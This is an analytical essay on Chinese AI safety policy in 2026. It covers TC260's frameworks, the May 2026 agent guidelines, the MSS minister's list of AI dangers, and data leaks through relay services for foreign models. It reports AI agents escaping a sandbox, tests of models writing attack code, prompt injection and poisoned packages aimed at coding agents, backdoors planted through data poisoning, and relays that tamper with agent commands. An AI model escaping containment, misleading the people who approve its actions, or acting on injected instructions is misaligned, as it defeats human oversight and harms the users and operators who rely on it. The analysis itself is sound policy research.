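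Officials may judge the likelihood of loss of control differently after the summer of 2026. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, had bypassed a British testing sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said on 1 September that frontier models bypassing sandboxes and attacking real production systems needed particular vigilance, according to a later version of the Reuters report in The Standard. CAICT's ranking had treated such behaviour as a remote possibility, although escaping a sandbox is still far less serious than competing with humanity for power.

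### Weapons and cyberattacks

The frameworks also cover deliberate misuse by people, and sometimes call this "loss of control" too. In 2025 TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The phrase here refers to dangerous knowledge reaching people who might misuse it. A count of how often Chinese documents mention "loss of control" would mix this meaning with loss of control over AI itself.

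TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists could get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. Its countermeasure was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data, but a model could still retrieve that material from outside documents. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training.

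The 2025 version was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 wrote that open-source base models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and that a defect in one could spread to every product built on it. It proposed strengthening the assessment of how such defects spread. Sheehan and Singer call this proposal unsatisfying. Many of China's leading models are open-weight and the government supports that, so a stricter response would have undermined its own policy.

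Other government documents cover AI-related weapons risks unevenly. The State Council's November 2025 white paper on arms control described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI risks. AI Safety in China suggests that the State Council may have wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted.

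There is more evidence about cyberattacks. In the 2026 preface, TC260 wrote that AI had made attacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and was reshaping the contest between attackers and defenders. CAICT had already tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI for such uses. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Plain-language requests for attack code gave people without expertise working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks, in which a user disguises a forbidden request. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

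CAICT's figures are for models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they show that CAICT was willing to publish poor results for well-known domestic companies.

### How to grade a risk

In 2025 TC260 introduced a scheme that grades AI risks by how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely people use it. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic. TC260 wants each industry's regulator to adapt it. The 2026 version has five grades, and industries are to add their own detailed rules.

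Suppose a power company gives its programmers a coding agent that can read the company's code, run commands and install software packages. The agent would score higher on intelligence than a tool that only completes lines of code, because it plans and carries out a series of steps. The nature of the application depends on which code the agent works on. A mistake on the billing website might expose customers' data, while a mistake in the software that controls substations might cut power to a city. The scale could be one team of ten programmers or every subsidiary in the country.

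A small trial on the billing website, with an employee approving each command, would plausibly get a low or middle grade. The same agent with permanent access to grid-control software across the whole company would get a grade near the top. The company grades each use of a model, so the same model can get different grades. These grades are only illustrative, since the energy regulator would have to set the actual boundaries.

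The grade should then determine the controls. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理*, a commentary by Chinese lawyers, describes several ways coding agents can go wrong. An attacker can hide a command in a prompt so that the agent deletes a directory or uploads sensitive files. An agent can repair a fault with code that looks legitimate but contains a backdoor, or install a poisoned package that gives an intruder access to live systems. If the power company followed the 2026 appendix, it would let the agent propose changes to substation software but require an engineer to approve them. It would also give the agent its own account, with no access to other systems, and close that account when the project ended.

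The company would also have to grade the agent again whenever its supplier changed the model. An agent that scored low on intelligence in March could get a much more capable model in an April update while keeping the same permissions. This is a small version of the "leap" that TC260 described in 2025.

### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

Some of these ideas had appeared four months before the 2026 framework, in the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The CAC, the planning ministry (NDRC) and MIIT jointly issued that document on 8 May. Until then, Chinese officials had concentrated on generative AI, model registration, content and data. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the document as the first in which they systematically treated agents as a separate subject of governance.

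Developers are to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. If the power company's coding agent issued an unusual command, for example, the company might flag it in a log, pause the agent, refuse the command and restore the last good version of the code. Planning for occasional failures is more realistic than asking developers to guarantee that there won't be any.

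Users are to know which decisions an agent makes on its own and to keep the final say. How much control this gives them depends on when the agent asks for approval. A programmer who must approve every command keeps close control but loses much of the speed gained by using an agent. One who approves only the overall goal may not learn about a bad step until the damage is done. The Mondaq lawyers also note that an agent can mislead the person who approves its actions. In their example, an AI finance assistant relies on a forged invoice and recommends urgent payment, and the manager trusts its explanation and approves the transfer.

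The May document lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. In an official Q&A quoted by Forkast, the CAC listed "loss of behavioral control" with privacy leaks and unauthorised operations. This idea of lost control is much more modest than the 2024 scenario of an AI that seeks power. An agent deleting the wrong database would count as a loss of operational control, even if the agent stops as soon as someone tells it to.

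"Controllable" has another meaning here. Forkast finds a push for "indigenous controllability" throughout the document, which supports agents that work with Chinese operating systems, Chinese foundation models and open-source chips. An agent could meet that aim by running on domestic products and still ignore its user's instructions.

The Mondaq lawyers describe the document as policy, which fits its title of "opinions". It guides officials and warns companies, but a company that ignored it would face legal consequences only if it also broke a binding law, such as those on cybersecurity or personal data. News reports have made it sound stricter than it is. Forkast calls it a regulation that "mandates" the user's final say, and Reuters describes rules that "require" developers to act.

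By September 2026, China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

### What a developer must do before launch

The CAC already requires public-facing generative AI to undergo a security assessment and registration. This gives the state a chance to stop a dangerous model before launch, so the scope of the assessment matters.

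China's binding AI rules seem to cover mostly content and data. Sheehan and Singer write that the core driver of these rules has been control of politically sensitive content, with privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns. CAICT similarly found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A model that refuses to discuss a banned political subject could do well on such a test and still write working attack code.

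Comments by Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, suggest that tests of dangerous capabilities are not routine. When the 2026 framework came out, he told state television that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If officials do not yet test guardrails regularly, they are unlikely to check regularly whether a model can copy itself or help someone make a pathogen. Individual reviewers may do so in particular cases, but there is no public evidence that a model has to pass such a test.

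Registration also covers only a particular provider, model version, set of functions and set of test conditions, which may not match how another company uses the model. Han Kun's *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）：AI治理*, a law firm's guide to robots and AI, therefore warns that using a registered model does not prove that the finished product complies with the law. The power company could build its coding agent on a registered chatbot model, but the registration would not cover what happens when the agent has access to a command line. If only employees used the agent, the company might not need to register it as a public service.

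The 2026 framework adds more layers of evaluation. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Testing would continue after launch and change with the technology. This would clearly improve on a single review, provided the spot checks covered dangerous capabilities and regulators could act on what they found.

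### Guidance that may become law

The framework imposes no duties, so critics can fairly object that it protects nobody. None of the three versions would let a regulator fine a developer merely for failing to build a circuit breaker or an approval step for high-risk actions. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers China's AI rules in general fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly implemented. He wants a comprehensive law that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI that posed an existential risk. No Chinese framework gives anyone that power, and Zhou concedes that legal scholars disagree about whether such a law is needed.

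Wen replies that guidance can work without being mandatory. In the Chinese interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he calls the framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Companies that follow it may also win more trust from customers. Regulators already use recommended standards this way, but he gave no example of a regulator using the framework to deal with loss of control.

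Sheehan and Singer make a stronger argument, that the frameworks forecast later standards. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, four months after the first version. Standards on labelling AI-generated content came into force within the year. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading. In January 2026 it sought public comment on a draft guide to the secure use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). The guide's drafters included institutes from the transport, health and education systems, two large state banks, and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, so people from the industries that must adapt the guidance are already involved.

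China's record so far is better on regulating AI-generated content than on keeping AI systems under control. Labelling helps readers recognise synthetic images, but it does nothing to stop an agent. Among the measures in the 2026 agent appendix, agent identity has advanced furthest and is now covered by a national document, GB/Z 185-2026. The GB/Z prefix marks the document as guidance, so even this measure has no legal force.

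It is also not entirely clear whom the frameworks are for. TC260 publishes them in both Chinese and English, and the 2024 version was explicitly tied to Xi's diplomatic initiative. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited the 2026 version a day after its release while calling for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He was answering questions about American AI researchers' warnings, shortly before a planned meeting between Xi and President Trump.

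Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the 2025 version was mainly for Chinese readers. The CAC released it during its domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and the text had already begun to produce domestic standards. The 2026 version came out at the same event, a day after Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published an article on the dangers of American models. The planned standard on agents should be better evidence than the timing. If the final text makes human approval and a working shutdown mechanism compulsory, part of the frameworks' response to loss of control will become law for the first time, but if it deals mainly with identity and content, the objection will remain unanswered.

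## What the Ministry of State Security says AI threatens

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) has warned the Chinese public about AI since 2023, mostly in short notices on its WeChat account. In September 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, went much further in an article for the CAC's journal, listing six dangers and naming two American models.

### From leaked data to poisoned data

The MSS's AI warnings in 2023 were about data leaks and cyberattacks, which were old concerns that now involved a new tool. For example, a hacker can ask a chatbot to write a more convincing phishing message.

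In October 2024 the ministry warned about AI tools that infer secrets. This is harder to prevent than a leak because nobody has to disclose anything secret. Suppose a shipyard advertises for a rare kind of welder, a supplier announces a contract and a resident uploads a photograph of the harbour. None of this is classified, but using AI to compare thousands of such items might reveal what the shipyard is building. Intelligence analysts have long done this by hand, and AI makes it fast enough to try on every shipyard in the country. Rules that grade each dataset separately don't help much, since no single dataset contains the secret.

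In July 2025 the ministry called AI a "hidden weapon", which implies that an enemy is using it. In August 2025 and again in April 2026, it discussed data poisoning, in which the Chinese model is the target of the attack.

Developers train language models on far more internet text than people could check, so an attacker can plant false text on pages that a developer is likely to collect. The attacker may want to teach the model a falsehood, such as the wrong dose of a drug, or create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until someone types a particular phrase. Backdoors are harder to find because a tester would have to guess the phrase.

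The ministry's August 2025 notice cited research in which a model's harmful output rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of its training text was false, and by 7.2% when only 0.001% was. Cutting the share of false text by nine-tenths reduced the increase by only about a third. These figures are increases, so they don't measure how often the model gave a harmful answer. The ministry also warned that the output of a model trained on false text can end up in the training data of later models.

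The same notice counted "biased views" as pollution alongside false information. In China, pollution could therefore include an unofficial account of Party history as well as a wrong drug dose. A campaign to clean training data could make models more accurate and also bring their answers closer to the Party line.

Over these three years, the ministry first treated AI as a way for secrets to leak, then as a weapon, and then as something China has to protect. It has also warned about relay services, which resell access to foreign models. But these are public-awareness posts, and the ministry may choose their subjects because ordinary people can act on them, so they are a poor guide to what its analysts worry about most.

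### An article in another agency's journal

Chen had written for the CAC's journal, *China Cyberspace*, in 2023 and 2025, and for the Party's theory journal in April 2026. The new article came out on the CAC journal's WeChat account on 13 September 2026. Chen signed it as both minister and the ministry's Party secretary, according to Stan's *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (2026). Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) calls it the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks.

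When Chen's article appeared, Xi was due to meet President Trump in Washington on 24 September, and officials from both countries expected to discuss AI risks beforehand. The day before the article appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower AI development. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports no sign of coordination, and Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down. His article was almost certainly not a reply to Amodei, because a minister's signed article probably takes more than a day to prepare. Chen more plausibly had the summit in mind.

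Although Chen heads the security service, he presented safety as a condition for going ahead with AI and did not ask for a slowdown. He began with a long summary of Xi's instructions, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. In this summary, AI is a strategic industry, and China should mobilise the whole country's resources to develop it while relying on its own technology, with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline requirement.

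### Six dangers in Chen's order

Chen put political security first in his list of dangers. He began with the size of the Chinese market, which had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026 and processed over 140 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). He then argued that "hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-generated text and pictures, and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours at low cost. He called this public-opinion and cognitive warfare that directly threatens China's political system and ideology.

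His statistics do little to support this. They work out to about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than anyone would read, so much of the traffic must come from software running in the background. And someone who uses a Chinese chatbot doesn't necessarily see more foreign propaganda. The argument about cost is better, because a propagandist who once had to pay people to write comments can now generate them with AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Infobae the example of a fake video in which Xi seems to announce something he never said. It could cause chaos before officials had time to deny it.

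The Business Times concludes from the order in which Chen lists the dangers that propaganda by hostile forces is Beijing's top concern. But Xi's security doctrine puts political security first, so a state security minister could hardly have begun with anything else. The order is good evidence of the ministry's official priorities but weaker evidence of which danger Chen thinks is most likely.

Chen turned next to cyberattacks, arguing that AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software and write malicious code. He said some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a route through a network and carry out complicated break-ins, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He named the American models in this part of his argument.

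Chen then turned to espionage and leaks. He accused foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to crawl websites, mine data and build profiles of people to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also said Chinese users had caused large-scale leaks by processing sensitive information with foreign AI products. He gave no figures or cases. His last example was "Lobster" (龙虾), the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in early 2026. He wrote that outsiders could use such tools to take remote control of a device or obtain the user's sensitive information. China Daily's English account, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), left out this example.

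Chen's fourth danger is foreign monopoly. He wrote that certain countries use their lead in AI theory, model design and computing power to hold others back in the name of national security, citing trade blacklists, technology controls, domination of industry standards and closed-source ecosystems. He did not name the United States but almost certainly meant it. This is a complaint about access to AI, while the rest of his list is mostly about harm from its use.

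Under social governance, Chen grouped several problems that European and American policymakers would recognize. He said that opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen existing prejudice, that misuse of personal information can destroy users' trust, and that it is hard to say who is responsible for automated decisions. He added that AI is developing faster than laws and ethical rules. Chen mentioned data poisoning only here, and only as a source of bias, although his ministry had issued two notices about it.

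Chen ended with war, arguing that whoever uses algorithms to observe, judge and strike more precisely will gain the initiative on the battlefield. He cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he said AI had helped to combine intelligence, support decisions, identify targets, assist combat and shape perceptions. He said AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one. He was concerned about who would have the better system, not that a targeting system might make mistakes or escalate a crisis. This is more an argument for building military AI than for limiting it.

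### Why he named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Chen's sentence about Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is narrower than many of the headlines about it. In the original Chinese, reproduced in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he calls the two models a "marker" (标志) of a stage at which AI greatly improves the discovery of flaws and the development of malware. He used them as evidence of a trend, and said that the trend endangered Chinese infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and Stan notes that he gave no example of an attack.

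A model that can use software tools finds a flaw much as a human researcher does. It reads the code and looks for a place where the programmer forgot a check, such as a field that accepts more text than the program has room for. It then runs the program with an input that should trigger the flaw, and tries again if nothing happens. If the program crashes, the model can try to turn the flaw into an exploit, which is code that makes the program do what the attacker wants. One flaw is rarely enough to reach anything valuable, so an attacker usually needs to chain several together. The first might open an employee's computer, the second reveal an administrator's password, and the third give access to the machines that run a factory.

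"Vulnerability industrialization" (漏洞工业化) means doing this in bulk. A human expert might spend weeks on one program, while someone with a capable model can run copies of the model on many programs at once. The number of flaws an attacker finds then depends more on computing power than on how many experts they employ. Repairs don't speed up as much, because operators such as power companies can't restart their control systems whenever a supplier issues a fix. Chen called the next stage "AI versus AI", in which automated attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

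This helps explain why he named these two models. Defenders can also benefit from a model that finds flaws, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China. Chinese banks and power companies therefore have no official access to the best tools for preventing the possible attacks. American officials would worry just as much if the strongest such models were Chinese and unavailable to American companies.

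There may also have been a diplomatic reason. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae the ministry had made clear that it saw foreign models as an active threat, which in his view drew a red line before the talks with Washington. That is plausible, though the technical reason would be enough on its own. But the technical reason doesn't explain why Chen named only American models, since CAICT had already got working attack code out of well-known Chinese ones.

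Chen cited no test results for either model, but evidence from elsewhere supports part of his argument. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months rather than years. According to Martin, the number of reported software flaws has since reached record levels. Attacks have not risen in proportion, so the figures so far show that finding flaws has become more industrial, but not that break-ins have. Defenders may be finding and fixing the flaws first, or attackers may be slow to use them or good at hiding their attacks.

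Some evidence also supports his claim that attackers need less skill. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to run what the company called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". Anthropic said the group found several zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in a major security product. It identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Nobody else has confirmed Anthropic's account of its own customers. If the account is right, it supports Chen's point about skill, but it also shows people in China using American AI to look for flaws, which he did not discuss.

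### What he wants done

Chen proposed seven remedies. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, the first was the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data. The second was for departments to work together and make AI security part of their other security work. The other five were better warning of risks, more innovation, stronger laws, new forms of publicity and mobilisation, and deeper international cooperation.

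Chen's most concrete proposal is an AI security supervision platform that would monitor risks and give early warning, backed by research on where the technology is heading. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore daily, adds that the government would close loopholes promptly and publish regular safety guides for companies and government departments. This approach would suit cyberattacks and leaks, which leave traces that someone can collect and share. Neither newspaper reports which agency would run the platform or what data companies would have to hand over. Running it would give the MSS a permanent role in supervising AI companies, though little might change if the CAC ran it instead.

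On innovation, Chen called for more research on the basic principles of AI, computing chips, development software and applications. He also wanted China to build national and local pools of data faster, along with the network that sends computing work from the crowded east to data centres in the west. These measures are meant to counter foreign monopoly. They would also give China more capable models of its own, including the ability to find software flaws, which Chen had just described as a danger.

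His legal proposal covers the research, development, application and supervision of AI. The current rules on generative AI don't cover models used only inside a laboratory, and a law on research could close that gap. China Daily reports that he wants such laws sooner, but it doesn't report what they would require.

Chen wants fair and open international rules and opposes what he called hegemonism and technological barriers. He described AI as an international public good that should help poorer countries close the "intelligence gap". Martin contrasts China's open-weight models, which fit this message, with the closed systems Chen criticised. But attackers anywhere could also use an open-weight model that is good at finding security flaws. Chen did not say how to reconcile openness with his warning about cyberattacks.

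### Which of these fears foreign researchers share

Scientists outside the Chinese government have also warned about the cyber risk. In April 2026 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua met other researchers at the Royal Society in London and signed a joint statement. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They feared for critical infrastructure, as Chen did five months later. But the scientists described a danger that all countries share and asked governments to cooperate, whereas Chen blamed hostile states and organisations.

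Opaque algorithms, unclear responsibility and leaks through chatbots are also ordinary concerns in democracies, and many foreign researchers study the military use of AI. Those researchers tend to ask whether a commander can understand and overrule a targeting system, a question Chen did not raise.

Other governments share only some of China's concerns about political security. A fake video of a president declaring war would be dangerous anywhere, and democratic governments also worry about foreign bots during elections. But the "institutional" and "ideological" security in Chen's article are concerns of a state in which one party must stay in power and its doctrine must go unchallenged. One difference is whether content has to be false to be dangerous. The fake video does, but an accurate AI-written summary of a forbidden episode in Party history could threaten ideological security because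 people might believe it.

Of the threats Chen names, foreign monopoly is the least likely to appear on a foreign researcher's list. American export controls hurt Chinese developers, but they do not make a model less safe in an engineer's sense of the word. Chen could include them because his subject was *anquan* in its broad sense.

This is why foreign reports contrasted Chen's article with the American debate, where the main fear is that AI might escape human control or threaten humanity. The Business Times reported that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. Gao similarly told Infobae that China was approaching AI safety as a rival, not as a partner in a humanitarian task. This view seems right about Chen but too broad for China as a whole, since Yao and Zhang signed the London statement.

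### What he left out

Chen's six dangers do not include loss of control. Every harm on his list comes from a hostile person or government, a careless user, or a system with ordinary faults such as bias. His warning about Lobster also concerned outsiders taking over a device, not an agent acting against its owner's wishes. The omission is striking because the CAC made loss of control a core risk in the framework it released the next day. Still, the omission doesn't prove that Chen dismisses the idea. The MSS probably does not treat loss of control as part of its job, since counter-intelligence officers look for enemies and another agency was already covering the subject.

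The ministry also leaves out biological weapons, although TC260 covered them in 2025 and the scientists in London had asked governments to act on AI-assisted biological misuse as well as cyberattacks.

Chen also wrote nothing about China's own hacking, or how AI might help it. Martin notes this omission because leaked technical documents, reported earlier in 2026, appeared to describe a state-backed Chinese training platform where users could rehearse attacks on the critical infrastructure of neighbouring countries. The platform may also have been used to train AI for such attacks. The documents suggest preparation but do not prove that an attack took place. In 2021 the United States and its allies blamed hackers linked to Chen's ministry, the MSS, for an attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers.

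Beijing routinely denies that it conducts such operations, even though Western governments and security companies have attributed many attacks to China. Officials often respond with accusations of their own. After the Exchange attack, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the charge a fabrication and described the United States as the world's largest source of cyberattacks. In October 2025 the MSS accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Some of these counter-accusations may be true, since the United States also spies on other countries' networks, but that would not make the charges against China false.

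## How information leaks through resale services for foreign models

Chen Yixin blamed the leaks through foreign AI products on some users' weak security awareness, according to Lianhe Zaobao. One route is the relay service, called an "AI transfer station" in Chinese, which resells access to several AI models through one interface. Chen's ministry had warned the public about these services in June 2026, and researchers have tested some of the harms it described.

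### Why there is a grey market

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their models out of mainland China, but Anthropic has stricter controls. It asks for a foreign phone number and payment card. Since September 2025 it has also refused any company more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever that company operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

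Chinese developers still want these models, mostly for programming. In *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, a South China Morning Post report, Jiang (2026) attributes this to the American models' stronger coding abilities. Relay operators take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and send the developers' requests through accounts that appear to belong to customers outside China.

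The most detailed description of this trade is a May 2026 ChinaTalk article by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian (2026) relied on desk research, public discussions among Chinese developers and informal conversations with people who know the market. She did not survey a sample of relays or test what they sold, so her study is better evidence of how the business works than of how large it is.

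Relays sell access by the token, and Qian found that a dollar's worth of Claude tokens usually cost one yuan, or about 14 cents. Some relays charged 10% or even 5% of the official price. In June, China Newsweek described large numbers of adverts on short-video platforms, including one for "pure-blood Claude" at 7% of the official rate. The buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, and companies that send their internal work through a relay.

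Operators explain their low prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals". First, they get access cheaply, for example by splitting one subscription among many users or, in the worst cases, by using stolen credit cards. Second, they can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model. The third "meal" is the record of what customers typed and what the model replied. Several Chinese developers have claimed that cheap access only serves to attract customers and that the real profit comes from these logs.

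A second investigation, by Matt Lenhard, had similar findings about the first "meal". According to Willison (2026), Lenhard found resellers using stolen cards and abusing free trials and unprotected customer-support bots. The software they use is mostly open source and has legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's own requests over several accounts, so running it is not a sign of bad intent.

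The market is large by at least one measure. Team Cymru, an American security company, confirmed 10,867 relay servers and later counted more than 80,000, with traffic coming from China and Hong Kong (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). One operator can run many servers, so there may be fewer businesses than servers. Team Cymru could not see the prompts or answers, so its figures can't show how much sensitive information passed through.

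Customers often don't know who runs a relay. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 relays used in 187 research papers. Fifteen had individual operators who disclosed no verifiable identity, and only one had a valid corporate registration in China. Four have since closed. A company whose data leaked through such a relay might have nobody to sue.

### The path of one prompt

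Suppose a programmer at a Chinese carmaker asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a car's battery management software. The agent runs on the programmer's laptop and uses Claude through a relay.

Even if the programmer typed only one sentence, the agent first collects what the model needs to understand the fault. According to Huxiu's *“中转站6TB”泄露* (2026), this can include the source code, its change history, internal documents and configuration files containing passwords. Until the agent sends the request, nobody outside the company can read this material, and the carmaker can still stop it from leaving. Once it leaves, which laws apply depends on what it contains. If regulators had classed the battery data as important data, sending it abroad without a required security assessment could breach the rules under the Data Security Law. Classified material would come under the state secrets law. Ordinary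 source code is more likely to be a matter of trade secrets and the programmer's employment contract.

The request then reaches the relay. The connections from the laptop to the relay and from the relay to Anthropic are both encrypted, but the first ends at the relay before the second begins. The prompt therefore exists as plain text on the relay's server, as do the model's answer and everything that passes to and from the agent's tools. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this as the normal design of such a service. Huxiu compares the encryption to a sealed envelope, which keeps out thieves on the road but not the middleman the sender gave it to.

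The relay's operator, or anyone who breaks into the server, can therefore read, copy or sell the carmaker's code, or change it before passing it on. Some relays buy access wholesale from other relays, so several operators may see the same prompt. Qian says most relays operate illegally because they offer an AI service without the required filing and security assessment. An operator who steals or sells a customer's data may also violate the Cybersecurity Law's ban on stealing network data, and the privacy law if the data is about people.

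It is harder to say who is responsible for sending the data abroad. If the relay's server is in China, its operator sends the prompt across the border. But Qian describes relays as overseas servers, in which case the prompt has left China before the operator receives it. The carmaker might then be responsible for the transfer, even if its managers didn't know that the programmer was using a relay.

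When Anthropic receives the prompt, it can read the code and keep it under its own data policies. An American court could order the company to hand over what it keeps. But Anthropic sees the relay's account and network address, not the programmer's, and may not know the code belongs to a Chinese carmaker unless the carmaker's name appears in it. China's data export rules mainly bind the sender, so Anthropic would probably not break them just by receiving the prompt. If the relay has secretly switched to a Chinese model, Anthropic never receives the code, even though the programmer paid for Claude.

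The same disguise weakens Anthropic's safety controls. If someone used a relay to ask for help with a weapon, Anthropic could close the account, but Qian writes that the relay's suppliers can replace it within hours. Someone could also spread a harmful project over many accounts so that each request looked innocent.

The answer returns through the same relay, which can change it. A changed answer would mislead a chatbot user, but an agent can act on it before anybody reads it. For example, the relay can replace the name of a standard software package in Claude's install command with that of a malicious one. The agent then installs the malicious package with all the programmer's permissions. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* adds that the agent cannot tell a real answer from a substitute. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), such tampering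 can change a company's code repository as well as what the programmer reads.

An agent also sends the result of each command to the model to get the next step, so a repair that takes forty steps gives the relay forty chances to copy something or interfere.

### The warning of 8 June 2026

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) published its notice about relays on WeChat on Monday 8 June 2026, and Xinhua reprinted it the same morning. The tone was fairly mild. The ministry described relays as a convenient and relatively cheap way to use several models, and acknowledged that they "fill a market gap" (translation by the newsletter Sinocism). It then described four risks, but named no relay, victim or law and gave no figures.

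**Retained and resold data.** The ministry warned that relays store what users submit, sometimes without proper encryption, and that some secretly keep the data and sell it to other model developers for training. A relay's design makes this possible, but it is less certain that operators do it routinely. Qian calls the systematic sale of logs unverified, yet later in the same article she writes that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". Her best evidence is several collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, whose publishers don't make clear where the text came from. It could have come from relay logs or from someone using an ordinary account.

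More direct evidence came on 10 September, three months after the notice, when the security researcher Chaofan Shou reported finding working passwords and keys in about 6 terabytes of data from a Chinese relay. *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, states in its headline that he bought the data, which included Claude sessions. According to Huxiu, the keys were enough to take over internal systems at 19 technology companies, including Huawei, Xiaomi, the carmaker NIO and the AI developer MiniMax. They also gave access to systems at seven state research bodies and other key institutions, including the University of Science and Technology of China.

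If Shou is right, this is the largest disclosed leak of Chinese information through a relay, and it shows that at least one relay's logs had been for sale. But both reports rest on his account, which has not been independently confirmed. Other researchers can't easily check it, because testing someone else's keys by logging in with them would be a break-in.

The case also differs from what the ministry described, because a thief looks for passwords, while a developer that buys logs to train a model wants examples of good programming. The buyers the ministry had in mind could well be Chinese, since Chinese developers have an obvious use for Claude's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is the main reason American officials worry about relays. A carmaker's code might therefore end up with a company in Hangzhou without any foreign intelligence agency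 being involved.

**Cheap models sold as expensive ones.** The ministry warned that some relays pass off a weaker model as a stronger one, cut computing power or turn off checks, which makes the answers less reliable. This is the best documented of the four risks, and the evidence was public before the notice. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA security research centre in Germany, compared three popular relays with the official services. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, while what the relays sold under the same name got about 37% right.

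They also tried to identify the models behind 24 of these relays' endpoints, each an address sold as access to one named model. They sent specially written questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the test, and three more gave answers noticeably different from those of the official model.

Qian writes that the team audited 17 relays, but the team identified 17 and tested only three. Those three were popular services, and Zhang and colleagues decline to generalise from them to the other 14. They tested OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models but not Claude, so their results don't show how often relays sell another model as Claude. A failed test also doesn't prove that the operator meant to cheat, though a drop of more than 40 points on medical questions matters to the buyer either way. Swapping models harms the customer without leaking anything,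 so the ministry's decision to include it suggests that the ministry was also advising consumers.

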